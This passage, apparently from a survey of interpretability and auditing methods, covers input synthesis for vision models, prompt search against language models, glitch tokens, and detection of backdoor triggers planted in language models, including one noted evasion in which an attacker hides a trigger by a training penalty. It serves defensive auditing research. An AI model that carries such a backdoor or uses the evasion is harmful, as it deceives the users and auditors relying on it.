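TextCAVs needs images to train the map, though not for each concept. Nicolson and colleagues used a fifth of ImageNet's training images for one network and the whole X-ray training set for the other. Unrelated photographs might be enough for a bird classifier, but an outsider examining a radiology model would need to find suitable scans and a CLIP-like model that works on them.

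### What a generator or vocabulary leaves out

All these methods can reveal only things that their generator can produce or their vocabulary includes. TextCAVs cannot rank a hospital's metal token, for example, if the vocabulary doesn't include it. For ImageNet, the vocabulary came from asking a language model what people usually see around each class, which is a poor way to discover something unexpected.

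Words are especially limiting for units inside a network. Zhou and colleagues tried DEXTER on a DINOv3 feature that looked like a wing pattern. DEXTER's best picture reached an activation of 1.4, while other methods reached about 15. DiffExplainer's soft prompts could produce strong activations, but people rated the clarity of its pictures at only 1.8 out of 4 on average, lower than MACO's. Zhou and colleagues argue that text can describe class names well but can't convey enough detail for fine visual patterns. *DiG-IN* (2023) also found that a standard prompt failed to activate specialized units strongly, and got much better results by optimizing the generator's inputs directly.

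The generator's training matters even without text. When Zhou and colleagues replaced their diffusion model with one trained only on faces, one automatic measure of picture quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48, although another hardly changed. Neither measures whether the pictures show the right feature, and the replacement could reduce that more than it reduces quality.

A generator also adds its own associations to the images. Fathi and colleagues turned Stable Diffusion 2 into a classifier by checking which description best helped it reconstruct a picture. When the background changed, its accuracy fell far more than OpenCLIP's. A model that ties objects so closely to their surroundings is likely to draw those surroundings unprompted. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) reports that such generators have persistent gender, ethnicity and age biases,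 which small changes in wording can greatly amplify. If an audit of a hiring or age classifier produces mostly images of men, the cause may be the generator rather than the classifier.

Carnemolla and colleagues tried to rule out this kind of contamination by starting DEXTER's search from a misleading word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger". The scores barely changed, so the starting word does not seem to matter much. But both searches used the same Stable Diffusion model, so any background it tends to add would have appeared in both sets of pictures. Such tendencies can be misleading. In one of Sarkar's experiments, the generator changed an object's size whenever it changed the drawing style. This raised the F-value for style from 2.4 to 7.1 and lowered the F-value for size from 11.4 to 3.6, so an examiner would have wrongly blamed the style. Sarkar detected the problem by comparing the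 results with those from a perfect generator, which is not available for photographs.

Generated pictures also differ from real ones in ways that people miss. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) recreated 10,400 photographs of bears and big cats with modern generators and found that a network could easily tell the copies from the originals. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) suggests that classifiers trained on generated images do worse on real ones, likely because the generated images have distorted textures and fine detail and lack variety. A classifier being tested may react to the same distortions, so its error rate on generated pictures could be well above or below its rate on real ones. In the bear and cat study, however, models that made more errors on synthetic images also tended to make more on real ones. Generated pictures may therefore be enough to show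 which of two backgrounds causes more errors, but an examiner would need real photographs to measure the error rates.

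## Synthesizing prompts for language models

DEXTER's search had to end in real words, and every search for prompts has the same constraint. A word can't be adjusted gradually like the color of a pixel, because there is nothing between "lake" and "pond" that a user could type. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It converts each token to an embedding and uses the embeddings to compute a probability for every possible next token. GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁵⁶ possible prompts of 12 tokens.

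A program could adjust the embeddings by gradient ascent, as if they were pixels, and then replace each one with the nearest real token. But Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) note in *Fluent dreaming for language models* that this replacement can undo much of the gain in activation. Most methods therefore work with real tokens throughout and use the gradient only to choose which substitutions to try.

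### One substitution

Suppose the prompt is "walk near town" and an examiner wants to raise the logit of "heron" as the next token. The program keeps "walk near" and looks for a replacement for "town". Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but suppose these have only two, a and b. Suppose also that the logit is 3a + b − 3a² when the first two tokens are fixed, and that "town" has the embedding (0, 0). The gradient there is (3, 1), so the estimated gain from replacing "town" with a token whose embedding is (a, b) is 3a + b.

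| Replacement | Embedding | Estimated gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| bank | (1.0, 0.2) | 3.2 | 0.20 |
| river | (0.8, 0.3) | 2.7 | 0.78 |
| pond | (0.5, 0.8) | 2.3 | 1.55 |
| desk | (−0.2, 0.4) | −0.2 | −0.32 |

One gradient calculation estimates the gain from every token in the vocabulary. These estimates are poor because a gradient describes only tiny changes, and replacing a token is a large change. Measuring the actual gain requires running the model on each new prompt, so the program tests only the k tokens with the highest estimates and keeps the one with the largest actual gain. If k is 3, it tests "bank", "river" and "pond", and keeps "pond". If k is 2, it never tests "pond" and keeps "river". The program then moves to another position in the prompt and repeats the process.

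### ARCA: searching for a prompt and its output together

Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, introduced ARCA, which changes the tokens of both a prompt x and an output o to maximize

φ(x, o) + λ log p(o given x)

The function φ scores how well the pair shows the behaviour of interest, such as an English reply to a French prompt. The other term favours outputs that the model is likely to produce. The search accepts a pair only if the model produces exactly the output o when it always picks the most probable next token.

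Searching for the prompt and output together helps when a behaviour is rare. A search that changed only the prompt would have little to guide it until some prompt happened to produce the behaviour, whereas ARCA can adjust the output towards the behaviour from the start. To replace an output token, ARCA computes exactly how probable each candidate is after the preceding tokens, and uses gradients only to estimate the candidate's effect on later tokens. It also averages gradients taken at several random tokens, which improves the estimates for candidates whose embeddings are far from the current token's.

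In one test, Jones and colleagues looked for prompts that made GPT-2 name each of the 100 US senators. ARCA succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 58% for AutoPrompt, an earlier method that uses a single gradient. Some of GPT-2's completions were wrong or outdated. It completed "Oklahoma Senator" with John Cornyn, who represents Texas, and "Florida governor" with Rick Scott, who had left that office. In a harder test, which required finding both a harmless prompt and a toxic continuation, ARCA reliably succeeded and AutoPrompt never did.

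These success rates measure how well the search works more than how the model behaves. Jones and colleagues count it as a factual error when the model completes "Russia USPS chairman" with Senator Ed Markey, but that prompt has no right answer and the model had to continue it somehow. They found that many prompts were gibberish, and made them more natural by rewarding probable text and keeping the opening words fixed. Still, some of the associations were not specific to GPT-2, since about 20 of 100 short prompts that made it produce toxic comments also did so with the larger GPT-3.

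### Fluent dreaming

Fluent dreaming is feature visualization for text. For a prompt t of n tokens, Thompson and colleagues maximize

f(t) − (λ/n) Σ −log p(tᵢ given the tokens before it)

where f is the activation of a unit or any other number computed in the network. The second part is the prompt's average cross-entropy, which is low for ordinary text. Its exponential, the perplexity, is easier to picture: a perplexity of 40 means that the tokens were about as hard to predict as a choice among 40 equally likely ones. That is roughly typical of 12-token snippets from the Pile, a large public collection of text.

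Nobody knows the best λ in advance, so the program keeps eight prompts, each with its own λ between 0.1 and 10. In each of 300 rounds, it makes 32 variants of every prompt by substituting one token, then keeps the best prompt for each λ. One target was the lead of "dog" over the next most likely token, with "dog" itself banned from the prompt. Among the published prompts for this target, these score highest at three values of λ:

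| λ | Prompt | Lead of "dog" (logits) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your | 0.97 | 91 |
| 1 | canine not running is shown by 1. >The | 3.24 | 208 |
| 0.1 | `canine not running="{{ shown standing1. > The` | 4.57 | 6,718 |

As with images, the input that the model scores highest is the hardest to read.

The most informative example was a unit in Pythia-12B, an open language model, that responded to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". The search also found the misspelling "exmaple" and odd combinations such as "ie example, if". Finding these in real text would have required a very large collection. At a cross-entropy of 4, the synthesized prompts reached activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the best examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile.

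However, many unrelated prompts also activated the unit, up to a level of about 5. It responded mainly to examples only above that level, so looking only at the prompts that activated it most would make it seem more specialized than it is. Over 60 runs started from different random prompts, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Each run took about 200 seconds on one GPU, so repeating the search is practical. For another unit, the search produced high activations but no clear explanation. None of these experiments looked for a flaw in the model's answers.

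### Tokens that the model barely learned

Some inputs cause errors because they were almost absent from training. Developers often build a model's vocabulary from one collection of text and train the model on another. A string that is common in the first and missing from the second gets a token that the model never learns to use. Rumbelow and Watkins described these "glitch" tokens in a February 2023 post named after one of them, "SolidGoldMagikarp". A glitch token in a prompt can make a model produce garbled or invented text.

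Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, find these tokens from the model's weights. Many training procedures shrink all the weights slightly at every step, and only tokens that appear in the text get updates that counteract the shrinkage. If an unused embedding shrinks by 0.01% per step, it has less than 1% of its original length after 50,000 steps. The method therefore ranks tokens by the length of their embeddings. Some models use the same embeddings for input and output, and for these it measures how closely each embedding points in the same direction as the average of known unused tokens:

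distance = 1 − (e · u) / (‖e‖ ‖u‖)

Here e is the token's embedding and u is that average. The program then prompts the model to repeat each token in the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary. It confirms a token if the model always gives it a probability below 1%.

| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens tested | Tokens confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.7B | 50,277 | 993 | 14 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 |
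| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 |

Typically, between 0.1% and 1% of the tokens in a vocabulary failed the test. GPT-J had many more such tokens than Pythia, probably because it reused GPT-2's vocabulary but was trained on different text, while Pythia's vocabulary came from the same collection as its training text.

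Land and Bartolo's method is one of the few with a direct estimate of how much it misses. When they tested every token of OLMo, a model with public training data, 191 failed. Testing only the 2% of tokens that the method's embedding measures ranked as most likely to fail had found 175 of them, or 92%. These measures also closely tracked how often each token appeared in the training data, so an outsider can use them to learn something about what was missing from that data without seeing it.

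The method needs weights, but its results can apply to closed models that share a known vocabulary. Land and Bartolo identified tokens in open models, then found that OpenAI's models before GPT-4o mishandled many of the same tokens. *AnomaLLMy* (2024) looks for anomalous tokens using only queries, by checking for low-confidence single-token predictions.

### Using one model to question another

A language model can also write the prompts itself. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, train an investigator model to write prompts that make a target model behave in a stated way. The training maximizes

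R + β₁H − β₂C

where R is the average log-probability of the desired reply, H is higher when the prompts are more varied, and C is higher when their text is less probable. It has three stages:

1. Collect ordinary prompts and the target's replies, and train the investigator to predict each prompt from its reply.
2. Have the investigator write several prompts for a desired reply, and train it to favour those that make the reply more likely.
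3. Repeat stage 2 with a penalty for prompts that earlier versions would have written.

Without the penalty, the investigator tended to keep asking the target to repeat a given text. If the examiner can only describe a behaviour, another model judges whether a reply fits the description. In that case, the search first finds a reply that fits, then a prompt that produces it.

In one experiment, the investigator tried to make Llama 3.1 8B affirm common misconceptions. It succeeded for 85% of 3,600 descriptions, using the best of 25 prompts for each. It also succeeded for 81% of 3,804 descriptions of abnormal behaviour taken from a psychiatric manual. Stage 1 alone achieved 82% and 76%, so most of the success came from learning what kind of prompt usually precedes a reply. One prompt, a natural question that did not suggest the error, asked what cues matadors use to provoke bulls. The target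 replied that the cape's colour helps, though it is a myth that red angers bulls.

This investigator has to be told what behaviour to look for. Newer agents also generate their own hypotheses, and *AuditBench* (2026) gives one such agent tools for sampling from the target in unusual ways and for reading the target's activations.

### From single failures to failure modes

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a tree search to find errors, then groups them into failure modes to show what they have in common. Each node in the tree is a question that the program has already asked the target model. Starting from a node, GPT-5.2 writes either a question on a neglected topic or a close variation of the current question. It can search the web and run code to work out the correct answer.

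The program decides where to continue by adding a bonus for little-explored nodes to the observed failure rate:

E/N + β √(log M / N)

Here N is the number of questions generated from a node, E is the number of those the target got wrong, and M is the number generated from the node's parent. If β is 0.5 and M is 12, a node with 6 errors in 10 questions scores 0.85, while a node with 1 error in 2 questions scores 1.06. The program explores the second node next, despite its lower error rate, because two questions are too few to judge it.

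Next, a language model describes each error, and the program groups failures with similar questions and descriptions. To define a group, a model reads a few typical failures, along with borderline ones paired with similar questions that the target answered correctly. These pairs help show where the weakness ends. For example, if the target failed to convert miles to kilometres but correctly converted between pounds and kilograms, "unit conversion" would be too broad a description.

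Across 12 target models and five starting benchmarks, 31% to 90% of the generated questions led to errors. The search favours questions like those the target has already got wrong, so these figures are not ordinary error rates. For Llama 3.1 8B, Huang and colleagues found 19 groups of failures among the generated questions, compared with 4 among its failures on existing benchmarks. Both sets contained about 240 grouped failures, so the difference is not just due to finding more errors. But 37% of this model's failures fit no group, as did about half of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

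### When the judge is wrong

A search for failures needs a way to judge which answers are wrong, and it will also find cases where the judge is mistaken. Jones and colleagues first used a neural network to score toxicity, but their search algorithm, ARCA, found harmless text that the network scored as toxic. They switched to a simpler score that adds up the toxicity of individual words, which is harder to exploit but ignores context.

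Li and colleagues used the same Llama model as judge and target. One description specified a reply agreeing that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires. The investigator wrote a first-person horror story whose narrator had been bitten, and the target continued it. Li and colleagues present this as a hallucination, although continuing a story doesn't show that the model believes it.

Trying more prompts makes at least one such error more likely. If a judge had an independent 5% chance of wrongly accepting each reply, at least one of 25 failed prompts would appear to succeed 72% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁵). Li and colleagues' success rate for misconceptions rose from 85% to 93% when they used 75 prompts instead of 25. Some of that gain may be real, but a fallible judge would also produce a gain.

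As with trojan detectors, false failures can outnumber real ones when the target rarely fails. If a judge wrongly rejects 3% of correct answers and the target gets only 10 of 1,000 questions wrong, about 30 of the 40 apparent failures will be false.

ProbeLLM reduces this risk by using questions with definite answers and checking those answers with tools. Huang and colleagues also had people review the questions and verdicts, and report that both were reliable. But GPT-5.2 wrote the questions and judged the replies, so the same error could affect both. The tree search could then generate variations of a misjudged question, making one mistake by the judge look like a failure mode of the target.

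Judges also make mistakes about actions. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) describes five disagreements over a judge's verdicts. In three of them, the judge counted a polite request from the model as a threat. Reading the flagged transcripts would catch this kind of error, but it would not show how many real failures the judge missed.

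### Recovering planted triggers

Trigger reconstruction for images compares a limited number of classes, but a language model can write any text. Gradient searches for triggers in language models have done poorly. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, they reached a recall of about 0.16 on Pythia models, no better than randomly sampling sentences. Methods published in 2026 do better by looking for traces that planting a trigger leaves in the model.

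Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, use the fact that models often memorize the examples that taught them the planted behaviour. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, works as follows:

1. Give the model only the formatting marker that comes before a user's message, and let it generate text under 510 different sampling settings.
2. Find strings that recur in the results.
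3. Put each candidate string before ordinary prompts, and measure how it changes the model's attention and output.
4. Rank the candidates by these signs.

A trigger tends to draw little attention from the rest of the prompt, because the model processes it almost separately. It also makes the output more predictable. For example, eight equally likely continuations have an entropy of 3 bits, which falls to 0.08 bits if a trigger raises one continuation to 99% and leaves 1% for one other. The scanner does not need to recover the whole trigger. In one small model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the behaviour about half the time.

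*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 trojaned models. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%. It needs the model's files and was tested on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). It works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and less well when the response varies, as with insecure code.

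The method also depends on memorization. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) reports only weak signs of memorization in a model the researchers had trojaned themselves. Their alternative trains a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then looks for other prompts on which the two models still differ. One of their trojans made a model quote Voldemort when users expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. Prompts close to that trigger ranked far higher than chance would predict. But the researchers had deliberately included some groups of prompts close to the triggers, and an auditor's collection might contain none.

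Khilar's method subtracts the original model's weights from those of the suspect fine-tuned model and measures how strongly the difference in the early layers acts on each token, without running the suspect model. Some tokens score highly after any fine-tuning, so the method compares each score with those from a few clean fine-tuned models. For example, a token that scores 9 is only one standard deviation above normal if clean models average 8.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, while a token that scores 3 is eight standard deviations above normal if clean models average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25.

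The method identified a token from the trigger in all 14 test models, which were built on two small language models. In one model, the trigger "Quartz ledger:" caused the model to agree with users' wrong suggestions, and the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. Khilar fixed the procedure before creating the test triggers, which makes the results more convincing. But an attacker who knows the method can hide the trigger from it by adding a penalty during training. In a test of this attack, recovery fell to zero and the trigger still worked every time.

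These successes mostly involve particular strings. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers defined by their meaning, such as a prompt implying that the year is 2028. They knew the planted behaviour, and could recover the triggers in toy models but not in more realistic ones. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains a trojaned model to state its own trigger.

### Natural questions and strange strings

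An investigator model keeps prompts realistic but limits what the search can find, as a pretrained generator does for images. A model that writes ordinary questions is unlikely to produce "Quartz ledger:" or a glitch token. Gradient search does not favor realistic prompts unless the examiner adds a constraint, so it can reach inputs that no person or model would propose. Many of those inputs may never occur in use, though some, such as "exmaple", are common typing errors.

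The two approaches also need different access to the target model. ProbeLLM needs only the target's replies, and each test question costs less than $0.10. Li and colleagues' training also needs the probability the target assigns to a chosen reply. ARCA and fluent dreaming need gradients. However, an examiner can find prompts on an open model and then try them on a closed one, as Jones and colleagues did with GPT-3.

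Follow-up is easier with text than with images because an examiner can rewrite a strange prompt in plain language and count how often the error recurs. If "Oklahoma Senator" leads to John Cornyn, the examiner can ask in several ordinary ways who represents Oklahoma in the Senate. An error that disappears in every rewording may still matter if attackers can choose the input, but it is weak evidence of how the model answers ordinary users.

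## How often the methods reveal flaws planted on purpose

When a method reveals flaws in an ordinary model, an examiner can't tell how many others it missed. Researchers therefore plant flaws, usually trojans, and count how many the method reveals. They can also check whether an answer is right. For example, if someone looks at a synthesized picture and concludes that forks make the model predict "cicada", the researchers know whether they planted that link.

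### Twelve trojans in one classifier

Casper and colleagues built the most widely used test of this kind for synthesized images in 2023. They took a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet and planted 12 trojans in it by training it for two more passes through the data, with a small share of the images altered or relabelled. They used three kinds of trigger and chose the target classes at random:

| Kind of trigger | How the researchers planted it | Triggers | How often it worked |
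|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Pasted a small picture into 1 in 3,000 images and changed the label | Smiley, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 92% to 98% |
| Style | Redrew 1 in 3,000 images in another texture and changed the label | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 82% to 100% |
| Natural object | Changed the label of about 1 in 1,500 images, all of which already showed the object | Fork, apple, sandwich, donut | 31% to 43% |

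Half of the patch and style triggers worked on any image, and the other half worked on only one source class. The green star, for example, made the network classify wallets as orangutans. To teach the network this restriction, the researchers also added the star to images of other classes without changing their labels. They blurred the edges of the patches so that the network could not rely on a sharp border to detect them. The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

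They then tested nine methods: TABOR, adversarial patches, two versions of robust feature-level adversaries, SNAFUE, and four forms of feature visualization. The four forms built the picture from either waves (the Fourier method) or a CPPN, and maximized either the target class's logit or inner units that contribute to it. Each method produced 100 pictures per trojan, and the researchers kept the ten with the best loss. For each method, 100 people looked at these pictures and tried to pick each trigger from eight options. Another 100 people saw the pictures from all nine methods together. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

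The group that saw the results of every method did best, with 49% correct, but its lead over the best single method was too small to be statistically significant. If participants either recognized the trigger or guessed at random among the eight options, they recognized it about 42% of the time, since 0.42 + 0.58/8 is roughly 0.49. Casper and colleagues still recommend using several methods, because different ones succeeded on different trojans in ways that were hard to predict.

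The best single methods were feature-level adversaries, SNAFUE, and CPPN pictures of the target class. TABOR and the Fourier visualizations gave no convincing sign of success. The Fourier and CPPN pictures of the target class had strikingly different results even though both methods maximize the same logit and differ mainly in their priors. The CPPN's smooth shapes may suit triggers that people can easily recognize.

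Pictures of inner units helped less than pictures of the target class. Casper and colleagues suggest that a network usually represents a trigger through several units together, and that many of the units it uses to recognize a class such as "bullfrog" are unrelated to that class's trigger.

No method worked for the four style triggers. If the group that saw everything was only guessing on those, it must have averaged about 67% on the other eight. An examiner's chance of finding a flaw therefore depends heavily on the kind of flaw, and a different mix of triggers would have changed the overall figure of 49%.

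The researchers also had CLIP take the multiple-choice test. People performed better and more consistently, so an automatic version of the test is not yet a good substitute for testing people.

### When the examiner already has the trigger

Casper and colleagues also tested 16 saliency methods, which mark the parts of an image that most affected the model's prediction. These methods need an image to work on, so the researchers gave them images that already contained a patch trigger. This was a large advantage, because a method only had to mark the patch. The researchers scored each method by the pixel-by-pixel correlation between its map and the patch's true position, across 100 images.

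For comparison, the researchers used an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines in an image and ignores the network. Most saliency methods struggled to beat it. Only occlusion, which covers one region at a time and measures how the prediction changes, consistently beat it in both networks tested. Five others did slightly better on average.

Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis methods do more with less information, since these methods had no images of the triggers. This fairly describes what each kind of method needs, but the two sets of scores are not directly comparable because one measures where a saliency map is bright and the other measures what people recognize. A map that only roughly covers a smiley could have a low correlation and still be enough for a person to notice the smiley.

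### Four secret triggers

The 2024 competition used the same network. Entrants tried to beat the 49% record with ten pictures or captions for each of the 12 trojans, and RFLA-Gen2, an entry by Yun and colleagues, set a new one. There was also a harder challenge. The network contained four more trojans, all with natural objects as triggers, and entrants had to name the objects without a list of options. Casper and colleagues report these guesses:

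| Trigger and target | How often it worked | SNAFUE | Prototype generation | FEUD | TextCAVs | RFLA-Gen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon → lawn mower | 24.2% | Spoon | Spoon | Spoon | Spoon | Wooden spoon |
| Carrot → drum | 32.2% | Barrel | Carrot | Basket | Carrot | Carrot |
| Chair → coho salmon | 17.6% | White dog | Chair | Chair | Chair | Chair |
| Potted plant → punching bag | 40.0% | Boxing gloves | Christmas tree | Potted plant | Potted plant | Flowerpot |
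| Number right | | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Fifteen of the 20 guesses were right. This is some of the best evidence that synthesis methods can reveal a flaw the examiner does not know about, especially since these triggers worked less than half the time. Four of the five entries named the chair, the weakest trigger, so it was not the hardest to find.

However, the entrants were specialists who could study the results at length, and they apparently knew the four target classes, since the organizers describe only the triggers as secret. An auditor would have to examine all 1,000 classes. In one of the wrong guesses, SNAFUE may have revealed an association that the network learned from ordinary photographs, since boxing gloves often appear with punching bags.

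FEUD, short for Feature Embeddings Using Diffusion, works in three stages:

1. Synthesize a patch that makes the network predict the target class, with penalties for resembling that class and for abrupt changes between pixels, and a reward for contrast.
2. Use CLIP to describe the patch in words.
3. Give the patch and the description to a diffusion model, which redraws the patch more realistically.

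FEUD produced the most realistic pictures in the competition. But if CLIP gives a rough patch the wrong description, the diffusion model may produce a realistic picture of the wrong object.

RFLA-Gen2 builds on the robust feature-level adversaries that fine-tune a generator. It mainly adds a comparison between the examined network's mistakes and those of a clean network. For example, a network that has learned to label spoons "lawn mower" may start to confuse wooden spoons, a separate ImageNet class, with lawn mowers. RFLA-Gen2 checks whether the network assigns a candidate patch to one of these newly confused classes. Two of its guesses, "wooden spoon" and "flowerpot", are ImageNet class names, so this check may have contributed a lot.

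### The help of a clean model

The two entries that found all four triggers, RFLA-Gen2 and TextCAVs, both used a clean network for comparison. TextCAVs ranked words by how much more sensitive the trojaned network was to them than an ordinary ImageNet network. Suppose these are the sensitivities for "lawn mower":

| Word | Trojaned network | Clean network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
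| Engine | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Spoon | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

"Spoon" ranks last in the trojaned network alone but first once the clean network's values are subtracted. The subtraction requires a comparable clean network, which anyone can download for ImageNet but an auditor of a hospital's pneumonia detector may not have.

A comparison model is also less useful for accidental flaws. If two networks learned from the same photographs of waterbirds, both probably rely on water, and subtracting one from the other would remove the feature the auditor is looking for. The comparison model would have to be trained on data without the shortcut, and the auditor would already have to suspect the shortcut to choose that data.

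Prototype generation found three of the triggers without a clean network, but only after Tagade and Rumbelow switched from the logit to cosine similarity. A natural-object trigger adds a weak cue to a class that already has many strong ones, so the picture with the highest "lawn mower" logit will mostly show parts of lawn mowers, and the trigger, a spoon, may never appear.

To see why this can help, suppose the search compares the network's logits with a list that is 1 for "lawn mower" and 0 for everything else. With just one other class, a picture of a mower might give logits of (20, 2) and a picture of a spoon (8, 0.8). The mower scores much higher if the search maximizes the logit. But both pictures have the same cosine similarity, 20/√404 = 8/√64.64 ≈ 0.995. A diversity term, which the entry also used, can then push some of the pictures towards the spoon.

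Even after this change, strong natural features still dominated many of the pictures. Tagade and Rumbelow expect reliable detection to need larger batches and careful adjustment of the diversity term, and they warn that this could make the method hard to use at scale. An examiner who doesn't know whether a trigger exists also can't tell when the term is adjusted correctly.

### Telling abnormal models from normal ones

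An examiner may want to know whether a model is abnormal before trying to name its flaw. *Auditing Visualizations* (Denain and Steinhardt, 2022) tested whether pictures made from abnormal models differ from those made from normal ones. It used 24 abnormal ResNet50 networks and 12 normal ones that differed only in their random training seed.

Four of the five methods they tested were saliency methods. The fifth, Caricatures, starts from a photograph and synthesizes a new image that exaggerates the activations the photograph causes in a chosen layer. A program measured how different the resulting pictures looked, using a distance designed to match human judgements of similarity. The anomaly score was

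A = (average distance from the tested model's picture to the normal models' pictures) / (average distance between the normal models' pictures)

If those averages are 0.45 and 0.30, the score is 1.5. The researchers averaged the scores over 50 photographs, and counted a model as detected if its average was higher than that of every normal model. These are the results for Caricatures and for Integrated Gradients, one of the saliency methods:

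| What made the models abnormal | Models | Detected by Caricatures | Detected by Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noisy, restyled or adversarial images | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A trojan | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| The class number printed on some or all training images | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Blurred faces in the training images | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One class missing from the training images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

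Most of the ten models in the top row were also noticeably less accurate on ordinary photographs, so testing them on a standard test set would have revealed a problem anyway. Of the planted flaws, the printed number is the most like a spurious feature, and Caricatures missed it in three of four models. The model it caught was probably the one trained with a number on every image, whose accuracy on ordinary photographs also fell sharply. A method that detects every trojan can therefore still be poor at detecting shortcuts.

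Denain and Steinhardt deliberately made the test easy. Its normal models differ only in their random seed, while real models differ in much more. Half of the trojans came from altering 30% to 50% of the training images, a thousand times the share that Casper and colleagues altered for a patch. Denain and Steinhardt argue that failing such an easy test is strong evidence against a method, though passing it proves little. The test also allows some false alarms, because a thirteenth normal model just like the other 12 would have about a 1 in 13 chance of getting the highest score.

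Detecting that a model is abnormal doesn't reveal what is wrong with it, so the researchers also checked whether the anomaly scores were higher for images that set off the abnormal behaviour. They report this as an AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance. For the trojans, Caricatures scored between 0.69 and 0.93 at the latest layer tested and between 0.37 and 0.52 at the earliest. The saliency methods all scored at least 0.94. That looks better than the results against the edge detector, but here the methods had 12 normal models for comparison and only had to pick out the images with a trigger. For the printed number, even the late-layer Caricatures scored only 0.51 to 0.64.

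### Synthetic pictures and real examples

Studies with planted flaws test whether people can name a trigger. Other studies test whether synthesized pictures help people predict how a unit will respond to new photographs. In the main experiment by Borowski and colleagues, people were more accurate with real photographs than with synthesized pictures. They also reached correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs, and with more confidence.

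In a second experiment, with 23 people, the gap in accuracy between synthesized pictures and photographs grew from 10 percentage points to 19. With only one reference picture for each unit, accuracy was about 65% with a synthesized picture and 73% with a photograph. Experts did no better than other participants. Units that looked especially easy to interpret were not significantly easier than randomly chosen units, so an unlucky choice of units does not seem to explain the result.

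These experiments might favour photographs, since the task was about photographs. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* tested whether synthesized pictures give people a better idea of what causes a unit to activate. The 323 participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different place, and judged which copy would activate the unit more. They were right 67% of the time with synthesized pictures, 66% to 67% with other kinds of reference, including real photographs, and 60% with no references. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible would have been right 63% of the time. The study found no sign that synthesis provides causal information that photographs lack.

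*Capability ≠ Interpretability* measured how often people succeed in such tests just by ruling out the wrong answer. A control experiment replaced the photographs that most activate each unit with photographs from the middle of its activation range, which reveal almost nothing about it. Participants were still right 60.0% of the time for a ResNet50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. Earlier work had rated the ResNet50 as easier to interpret, with a score of 83% against 80% for the transformer. Relative to the new baselines, the transformer does better, with a gain of 27 points against 23 for the ResNet50. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a pilot for another study in which even the control group was right in 83% of trials, and attributes this to where the covered squares were placed.

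Newer studies use more open-ended tasks. Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people to describe class visualizations in their own words, then measured how close the descriptions were to the class names. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than the other methods'. Describing a picture freely is closer to an auditor's task than answering a multiple-choice question. But a match with the class name shows only that the picture is recognizable. Someone who wrote "metal token" for a picture of "pneumonia" would score badly, even though that would be the most useful answer.

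*Capability ≠ Interpretability* had 377 people either point to where a feature would appear in a new photograph or describe the feature. Participants saw a picture synthesized with MACO together with nine photographs and maps of the important regions, so the results don't show how much the synthesized picture contributed. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Participants were most confident about features from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, but scored lowest on them when asked to point.

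### Triggers that work but were not planted

In language models, a search can cause the planted behaviour without finding the planted trigger. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, gradient searches recovered the real triggers hardly better than random sampling did. But entrants had received the harmful strings that the models could produce, and *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input* (2026) reports that the best run found inputs that produced the right string 98.7% of the time.

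Like some of Neural Cleanse's reconstructions, such a result doesn't identify the inputs an attacker would use, so a developer who blocks the reconstructed trigger may leave the real one working.

The largest set of trials with planted flaws comes from TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that began in 2019. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) judge that trigger reconstruction was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitive rounds, especially as models grew larger. Methods that only look for unusual statistics in the weights were faster, but became much less effective on large models. Techniques that worked for images often failed for text.

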